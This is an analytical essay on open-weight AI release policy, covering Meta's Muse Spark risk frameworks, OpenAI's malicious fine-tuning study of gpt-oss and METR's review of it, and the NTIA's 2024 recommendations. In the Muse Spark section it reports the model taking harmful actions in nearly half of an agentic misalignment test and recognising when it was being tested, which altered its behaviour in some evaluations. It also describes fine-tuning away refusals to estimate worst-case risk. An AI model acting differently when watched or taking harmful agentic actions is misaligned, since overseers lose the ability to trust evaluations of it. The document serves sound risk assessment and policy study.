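Anyone could already download a model that did better than Muse Spark on the biological test and equally well on the operational one. That would have made it hard to argue that Muse Spark "uniquely" enabled a biological attack, as the 2025 framework required but the 2026 framework did not. The scores are a rough guide at best, since the models were tested without hostile fine-tuning and the tests don't measure how much a real attacker would gain.

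The cyber results were weaker. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the exercises in the Cybench benchmark on the first try, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That first-try score was high enough that the model probably passed Meta's 75% mark for ten tries in at least one category. But it scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which uses longer attack scenarios, and Meta concluded that it was far from being able to automate a catastrophic attack.

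For loss of control, Meta set example limits of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test. Muse Spark scored 89.1% on MASK and 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, just inside the limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions on that test. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In a follow-up, Meta found that recognising tests had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or launch decisions.

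Meta lowered the chemical and biological rating to moderate after accounting for safeguards. Its hosted system refused 98.0% of BioTIER requests, above the 80% Meta had set, and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents. Those figures are for Muse Spark inside the Meta AI product, which has filters that a downloaded copy would lack. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) made the same judgement about a follow-up model, which Meta also released only within Meta AI.

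All this justifies offering Muse Spark as a hosted model, but it does not explain why Meta withheld the weights. Meta did not test the model after malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would not have access to the weights. Under its own framework, Meta would have had to run that test before publishing the weights in April, but it has not shown that the model would have failed.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained the decision in an interview with Bloomberg. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that Meta kept the model proprietary because internal tests found risks it couldn't safely contain in an open release. Wang said that early training had triggered high-risk areas, "particularly around bio risk", and that a number of other risks were elevated. The remark about biology fits the published rating.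 It is less clear which other risks he meant, since the finished model was rated moderate or lower in both other domains, though an earlier version may have looked worse.

Wang's explanation is credible, because the framework makes it difficult to publish the weights of a model that has a high biology rating and refusals that can be removed. Commercial motives may also have mattered. Meta's framework lets the company consider factors other than catastrophic risk in final deployment decisions, so a model can stay closed without crossing any safety threshold.

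### From Zuckerberg's letter to Muse Spark Open

In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). His letter of 30 July 2025 was more guarded. He still wanted the benefits of superintelligence shared as broadly as possible, but said that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Being "careful" could mean publishing almost anything or almost nothing. The letter is best read as dropping a presumption in favour of release.

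By August 2026 Meta was again emphasising open models. It had signed an industry letter defending open-weight models in July, and on 10 August Zuckerberg published an essay on AI. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that it would be a mistake to restrict the open-source ecosystem, and that Meta would resume releasing "some" open-source models. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them. This would be a real change from the April framework, under which the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level and also decide whether to deploy it.

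On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. ICTbusiness' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy* describes it as distilled from Muse Spark 1.2, meaning Meta trained it on the larger model's outputs. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows nearly any use.

Press accounts disagreed about whether Meta would release the weights of the larger model, Muse Spark. Axios reported that Meta would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Muse Spark would remain closed. The article also misdated the model's debut to July, three months after it actually took place.

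Axios was right. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* confirms that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. The Oman Observer's account could be correct only in the narrow sense that Meta published a separately trained version and not the hosted model itself. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain hosted.

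Meta gave two safety grounds for the release, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). It said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently, and that the model had passed release criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April framework has a different name, and Mint doesn't explain how the two are related or what the criteria were.

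The licence protects Meta's business but adds no safeguard against misuse. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. Developers may fine-tune the model and distil smaller ones from it, so protection against hostile fine-tuning depends on the safeguards in the weights.

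The extra training is therefore the part that needs evidence. If it mainly improved the model's refusals, users can probably undo it, and Meta would need another reason to think it safe to publish a relative of a model it had rated high for biology. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, or fine-tuned it for harm and found that it stayed below the high level. It may also have judged the model against open models that were already available, as the 2025 framework would have allowed. The April framework requires Meta to promptly update its preparedness report when it releases a closed model openly, if the change materially alters its risk assessment. If Meta says only that the model passed, readers can't tell which of these reasons, if any, it relied on.

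## Capability after hostile fine-tuning: OpenAI's test for gpt-oss

Tests of a model as shipped are weak evidence of what people could do with it after retraining. So before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They judged the result against OpenAI's High threshold, the lower of two levels in its safety framework (the upper is Critical).

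### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which roughly means making a known kind of attack easier or more common. Critical capabilities are those that could well create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

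| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
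| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The biology threshold compares a model's help with what a novice had in 2021, which was web search but no modern chatbot. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's new release can't make an OpenAI model look less helpful, as it could under Meta's 2025 framework. The cybersecurity threshold has no baseline date. It refers to "existing bottlenecks", and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a bottleneck still counts as existing once another developer's model has removed it.

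OpenAI may deploy a model at either level, High or Critical, once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a person he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

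Much depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, argues that the document is "not much of a commitment" because OpenAI states no level of assurance for its safeguards. OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but only as examples.

### What OpenAI commits to on open weights

OpenAI doesn't promise to withhold the weights of a High model. It mentions releasing weights in only three places. It says testers should account for how much access attackers will have, which includes the ability to fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. It also says that publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment. In an appendix, it lists releasing weights among the forms of access it might vary from user to user, depending on how far it trusts them.

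The safeguard requirements nevertheless make it very hard to publish the weights of a High model. OpenAI has to show that malicious users couldn't cause severe harm with the model, either because they can't get dangerous help from it, because monitoring would stop them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are published, OpenAI can't monitor users or restrict access, so it can only argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model. Since users can remove refusals, OpenAI would have to rely on methods such as filtering the training data.

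OpenAI also requires strict security controls for High models, including limits on which employees can access them. These controls would be pointless if anyone could download the weights, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the requirement applies to an open release. The requirement seems to imply that OpenAI would host a High model and keep its weights private, but OpenAI hasn't said so explicitly.

OpenAI has a written exception that lets it lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release rigorously and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the exception more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would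 consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one.

That last condition would be hard for an open release to meet. If a rival published the weights of a High biology model whose only safeguard was its refusals, OpenAI could argue that publishing a similar model adds little risk, since attackers already have the rival's. But OpenAI's safeguards would also have to be more protective, and better refusals would hardly count because users can remove them from both models. OpenAI might qualify by filtering the training data more thoroughly. It could also host the model instead of releasing the weights, which is more protective than any open release. The clause therefore makes publishing High weights possible, though probably not easy, and leaves the definition of High unchanged.

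### The version in force

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

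OpenAI had not published a replacement for its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by early November 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that the April 2025 thresholds were still in use in late October, and the safety announcements that OpenAI posted up to 9 November include no new version.

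A Critical rating doesn't keep OpenAI from offering a model to the public if it hosts the model itself. GPT-6.1 Terra is rated Critical, and according to Help Net Security, OpenAI released it to developers and to subscribers on several ChatGPT plans, with the protections it had built for Astra.

### The malicious fine-tuning study

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, the day Hugging Face published *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Ruiz and Patel note in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that it was the company's first release of this kind since 2019. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, while the smaller one is meant for consumer machines such as laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory.

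The decision to publish involved two tests:

- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss until it reached High in biology or cybersecurity?
- Would the release advance what open-weight models could already do?

The framework requires only the test for High capability. OpenAI can release a model below that level without High safeguards, even if it is far more capable than every other open model. OpenAI gave the comparison with other models more weight than in its earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights.

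*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model. The researchers first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and they did not release the resulting models. They left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

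OpenAI assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Testing against such an attacker is more demanding than the usual practice of reporting how often the released model refuses.

OpenAI compared the biology version with its hosted model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

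| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
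| TroubleshootingBench (problems with unpublished protocols) | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

### Could an attacker bring gpt-oss to High?

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability, mainly because it was on the whole less capable than o3, which was itself below High. Its gap with o3 was small in biology. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was behind o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests but about level with it on SecureBio's. It beat the expert baseline of about 20% on the long written answers but stayed below the expert baseline of 54% on ProtocolQA, even after extra training aimed at that skill.

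The cybersecurity result was clearer. Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance on professional-level hacking puzzles, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. Without hints, no model succeeded in any of the five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses that more hacking practice wouldn't fix, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a live system.

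For biology, the argument depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. In July 2025, OpenAI started treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If o3 should also have been rated High, a model about as capable as o3 might be High as well.

A determined attacker might also get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and that they gave the model fairly simple tools. They did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

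OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half, with disappointing results. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They find this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker might gain equally little by putting the data back. But it is bad news for anyone hoping to publish a High model safely, because filtering is one of the few safeguards that could still work after the weights are published. Stricter filtering may work better, though, since halving the data is a mild measure.

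### Would the release advance open models?

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. When gpt-oss was tested without fine-tuning or web browsing, at least one open-weight competitor performed at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the competing models, so the real gap is probably smaller than the one they measured. This strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk, though the weaknesses in their training make their conclusion about High capability less secure.

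The exception is TroubleshootingBench, on which even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models. Biologists with doctorates wrote the questions from protocols that they had used and that weren't available online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. This is only one test, with 52 questions, but a lead on it is harder to dismiss than a lead on a public benchmark.

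Wallace and colleagues don't think comparing a model with other open models is enough. The baseline can rise with each release, possibly to High or Critical, so they ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. They think even small open models might reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

### What METR reviewed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and other outside experts reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI asked only for recommendations on how to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or test them better, and each had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI first sent a draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts of test runs, in which the fine-tuned model was o4-mini rather than gpt-oss.

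METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, how capable gpt-oss was overall, or whether OpenAI had good reasons for where it set the High threshold. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. This leaves out, for example, a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for anyone to build on.

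METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

- check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores;
- train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA;
- show how results change when the model gets more computing time to answer;
- state what resources the attacker has;
- separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability;
- publish clear criteria for rating a model High.

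OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. METR considers five of the urgent ones implemented and the one about criteria only partly addressed.

The missing criteria for a High rating are a serious gap, because outsiders can check whether gpt-oss scored below o3 but not whether either model was below High. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought ProtocolQA might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. OpenAI replied that it reaches its ratings through a "holistic process", and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not tell METR what those thresholds are, why it chose them or how it registered them.

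METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with a confidential draft, but it says it did not change its conclusions.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not think the tests ruled out High. He gave a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's High threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and a 35% chance that o3 would. Assuming gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, his figures imply that if OpenAI was wrong about o3, there is about a 71% chance (25/35) that it was also wrong about gpt-oss. So the fact that gpt-oss scored a little below o3 is not much reassurance for someone who doubts o3's rating. Greenblatt also suspected that the data filtering had done very little, though he put the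 chance of a large effect at around 40%.

Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, meaning the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. He thought the figure would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer releasing such models, or if the others were always at least as careful.

He still thought the release was good overall, because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused over the longer term. One benefit he named was that access to the weights helps safety research, including Redwood's own. His support was tentative, and he was reluctant to endorse the release strongly because people might die as a result of it.

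So Greenblatt and OpenAI agreed on the decision and on much of the evidence. He accepted that gpt-oss was probably not much more useful to a bioterrorist than other open models. But he thought the overall danger of models at this level mattered more than the comparison, because developers who look only at each other's releases can end up in a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about successive releases, but Greenblatt also estimated the deaths and weighed them against the benefits, while their study does neither. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies how large a single disaster must be to count, but it sets no limit on expected deaths.

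His figure of 2,000 is much less well supported than his criticism of the tests. One person with laboratory experience argued in reply that the available tests miss many of the practical skills needed to make a biological weapon. Another replied that gpt-oss posed almost no risk, because it did poorly on unfamiliar tests and often made things up. If they are right, the expected deaths may be far lower. But tests that miss important skills are also weak evidence that a model is below High, so the first reply gives OpenAI's case little support.

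### Open release since gpt-oss

OpenAI now describes open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI has not explained how that would work. A spokesperson said the framework should enable the United States to evaluate new models quickly, manage risks and get the most powerful tools to people who defend computer systems. The spokesperson also said China's progress with open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI signed the July 2026 industry letter defending such models.

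This commits OpenAI to very little, because a national framework could require a government test before anyone publishes weights, or it could leave the decision to developers and only ask them to report their results. OpenAI hasn't said which it wants, or whether the government should step in at the High level.

OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes no successor to gpt-oss or any other open-weight model. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described American open releases as voluntary one-offs and said that the leading labs don't publish even their older models. It attributed this partly to fear of distillation, which is more a commercial concern than a safety one.

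If OpenAI publishes another open model, the comparison with existing ones will be easier to pass than it was in 2025. Other developers have since released much stronger models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, so OpenAI could release one much more capable than gpt-oss without advancing the frontier. The biology threshold, however, still compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, so a more capable model is more likely to reach High.

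## Monitoring instead of restriction: the NTIA's decision of 2024

Meta and OpenAI set rules only for their own models, but a government can set rules for every developer. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government against restricting model weights for now. It recommended that the government watch for evidence that would justify a restriction and prepare to act on it.

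### The mandate

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 told the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NTIA, to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report to the president on their risks, their benefits and possible policies. Under the order, a dual-use foundation model is one that:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data that people haven't labelled);
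- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or would do so after easy modification.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if it has safeguards against these uses, so the definition covers what a model could do after someone tampers with it. OpenAI later tested gpt-oss for this too.

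The NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the cut-off for the size requirement. This excluded Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model with 860 million parameters that can produce sexual images of children. The best-documented harm from open models thus came from models outside the category that the president had asked about. The cut-off also excluded Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. The NTIA discussed smaller models anyway, and advised the government to consider factors besides size, such as a model's training data and its tested abilities.

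### The consultation and the three options

The NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 26 February and accepted responses until 27 March. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the comment period was too short. The NTIA asked, among other things, how long open models take to match closed ones, and how the risks of published weights compare with those of closed models and other software. It received 332 comments and held two public events.

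The outcome was the NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, which compares three approaches:

| Option | What the government could do | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Ban wide distribution of some weights, control their export, license access or require staged release | Makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to build on powerful models | Slows research, including safety research, and may drive investment abroad |
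| Monitor and prepare | Track models and their effects, and build the capacity to respond | Gives officials time to gain expertise and to target any later measures | Costs money, burdens companies and could fail to reduce the risks much |
| Accept or promote openness | Leave developers alone, or support open models through subsidies and procurement | Imposes the least regulation and helps academics and small firms | Makes it harder for the government to understand new risks or reduce them |

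The NTIA chose the second.

### Why the NTIA chose monitoring

The decision's first premise is that there wasn't enough evidence of marginal risk. The NTIA adopted the comparison that academic defenders of open models had proposed and made it stricter. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with published weights than with withheld ones, and greater than the risk from smaller models and from technologies such as search engines. To count in a decision about restricting weights, the risk must also come from future models "over and above" those that anyone can already download.

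This last condition lets the baseline shift with each release. The NTIA seems to have noticed the problem, because it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe open model. But it didn't explain how officials should apply both the condition and the warning to the same model.

The evidence differed by type of harm. The NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. The marginal risk in cybersecurity was unclear, though phishing and similar deception were perhaps the most significant part of it in the near term. The NTIA did find that open models had increased the risk of sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults. Its conclusion that the evidence was insufficient therefore applies to the overall balance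 of risks and benefits, and to the case for restricting large models in particular.

A lack of evidence favours neither publishing weights nor withholding them. The NTIA said it couldn't conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, so it needed another reason to recommend leaving developers free in the meantime.

The NTIA's second premise was that restricting weights would hurt researchers and start-ups. It noted that leading universities had only hundreds of advanced AI chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of 2024, so academics depend on published weights to study large models. Start-ups that build on open models also don't have to rely on a developer that might cut them off. The NTIA was less sure that open weights would increase competition among developers of the most advanced models, since a newcomer would still need the computing power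 to train one. It warned that open models could create a false impression of competition.

Some of the harm that restrictions would do abroad was diplomatic. The NTIA listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as actively supporting open models, and it thought that developing countries with access to American models might rely less on models from hostile states. If other countries kept publishing weights, an American ban would give up these advantages without removing the risk. But hostile states can download American models too, and the NTIA acknowledged that they could use them for military and intelligence work and so get around US controls on chip exports, though it didn't know how large this effect was.

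Another drawback the NTIA saw in a ban was that it would prevent researchers and officials from learning about the technology. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but unless someone says how much evidence would justify a restriction, it could be used to postpone one indefinitely.

The third premise, that the government must keep the option to restrict weights later, separates monitoring from promoting openness. The NTIA thought that a hands-off policy would leave officials unable to understand new risks or respond to them. It also accepted that restrictions can be most effective only before a capability has appeared in any open-weight model. The option to restrict therefore loses most of its value unless officials can foresee dangerous capabilities before open-weight models have them.

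### Collect, evaluate, act

The NTIA's main approach is to monitor closed models. It expected open models to match their abilities "within months or years", so a dangerous ability in a closed model is an early warning of the same ability in open models. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway".

In a hypothetical example, a hosted model acquires a dangerous skill in January, and open models catch up twelve months later. If officials need four months to confirm the finding and ten more to make a rule, open models will have the skill two months before the rule takes effect. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag, which would give officials more time. If a developer published the weights of the world's most capable model, officials would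 have no time to act before its skills were openly available.

The programme has three steps, set out in the NTIA's *Recommendations*:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should encourage audits of foundation models, including closed ones, and compel them where that is appropriate and it has the authority. It should fund research, and set criteria for which dual-use models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. It should also keep a portfolio of specific risks. Each entry would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.
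2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should measure the runway and compare the indicators with the thresholds. An indicator can be technical, such as the ability of an AI agent to manipulate the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy the materials for a weapon.
3. **Act on it.** The government could keep a model from the public altogether, allow only a hosted version, or give the weights to selected users. It could also order hosting platforms not to carry restricted weights.

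The third step also includes measures that do not restrict access to the weights, such as controls on dangerous materials, better phishing filters and stricter content moderation. The NTIA expected these to be the most effective way to reduce risk in many cases.

It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this. The recommendations name no agency to keep the portfolio and include no budget or deadline.

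### What "at this time" means

The NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". This commits the government to very little. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) points out that the NTIA doesn't make policy and that its report to the president was advisory. The report gave developers no legal right to publish weights, and it set neither a period during which the rules would stay the same nor a date for a review. It also didn't guarantee that a restriction would follow if the risks grew.

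The NTIA said officials should consider intervening once indicators cross their thresholds and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, and that restricting weights should require significant evidence of risk. But it set no thresholds, and it didn't say how to weigh, for example, a small chance of a pandemic against faster medical research. Even if a threshold were crossed, officials would only have to consider acting.

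A sample grid in the appendix of the NTIA's report is the closest the report comes to a trigger for restricting model weights. It covers the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. The columns show who could make one with a model's help, classed by degrees in a relevant field, and the rows show where that person could get the materials.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
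|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for possible responses:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
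- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: control the fine-tuning of hosted models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

Restricting the model is a possible response in eleven of the grid's sixteen cells, but the only response in two. In both, an average person or a hobbyist could make the weapon even though the law already regulates the materials heavily, so little is left to restrict except the model. The grid never includes restriction of the model as a response when the model helps only people with doctorates.

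The grid is much more precise than anything in the main text, and an outsider could use it to roughly predict a decision. But the NTIA offered it as an illustration and said that it wasn't suggesting actual thresholds. Even in the example, the responsible agency may decline to recommend any of the listed responses. The first response also combines open weights with closed models, so the grid doesn't show when a developer should have to withhold the weights of a model that the public can still use as a hosted service.

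In its chapter on analysing marginal risk, the NTIA warned that, without better research and monitoring, evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". If the evidence comes from a closed model, the government can still act before open models catch up, but if it comes from an open one, a restriction can apply only to later models.

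### What commenters asked for and what they got

OpenAI (2024) wanted developers to test models for catastrophic risks if they cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether the developers plan to publish the weights or host the model. Developers would have to reduce any high risk before release. For open weights, OpenAI wanted the tests to include the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. It would exempt cheaper models, since testing could use up much of a small developer's budget and these models seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also asked governments to strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

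The NTIA's recommendations include testing some models before release and giving such defences a large role. They don't include OpenAI's cost threshold, although the NTIA lists computing resources among the factors to consider.

The NTIA also read one piece of OpenAI's evidence differently. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its hosted models, and that they could not have done so if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. The NTIA acknowledged that hosting had helped, but observed that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones existed. Both points are fair. OpenAI's is about what a developer can do about abuse, and the NTIA's is about how much abuse withholding weights would prevent.

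The open-model scholars came closest to getting what they wanted. Twenty-one people, including Kapoor and Bommasani, signed a submission published by Stanford HAI (2024). They applied the marginal-risk paper's conclusions to the NTIA's question, argued that there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and suggested that the government also consider disclosure requirements. The NTIA adopted all of this in some form and quoted the submission in its notes. But the scholars had also asked that policy not burden open developers more than well-resourced closed ones. The NTIA kept the option of restricting weights, which would almost by definition burden open developers more.

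The NTIA adopted the monitoring that safety groups wanted but not the restrictions. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) made two main requests, for better methods of predicting when highly capable AI might arrive and for measures to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA accepted the first and left the second as something the government might do later. A narrower request from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more successful. Its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked only that the government consider whether targeted export controls on models with worrying biological abilities might be justified in the future, and the NTIA named export controls as a possible form of restriction.

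### Objections from both sides

Opponents of restriction had reason to object even to keeping the option of restricting models later. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open models with encryption, another technology with both civilian and military uses. It argued that restrictions would fail to address the risks and would slow innovation, reduce competition and make the United States less competitive. The NTIA agreed with much of this but replied, in effect, that restricting a narrow class of models would do less harm than a broad restriction, and that ruling restrictions out would leave the government fewer ways to respond if an open model created new biological threats. It also accepted that restrictions would work much better if other countries adopted similar ones.

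The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, objected to relying on tests. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) agreed that the systems of the time probably weren't catastrophically dangerous, but argued that future ones might be, that nobody has a reliable way to rule out unexpected abilities after training, and that nobody can undo a release. The fuller submission, MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), focuses on the risk of losing control of powerful autonomous systems.

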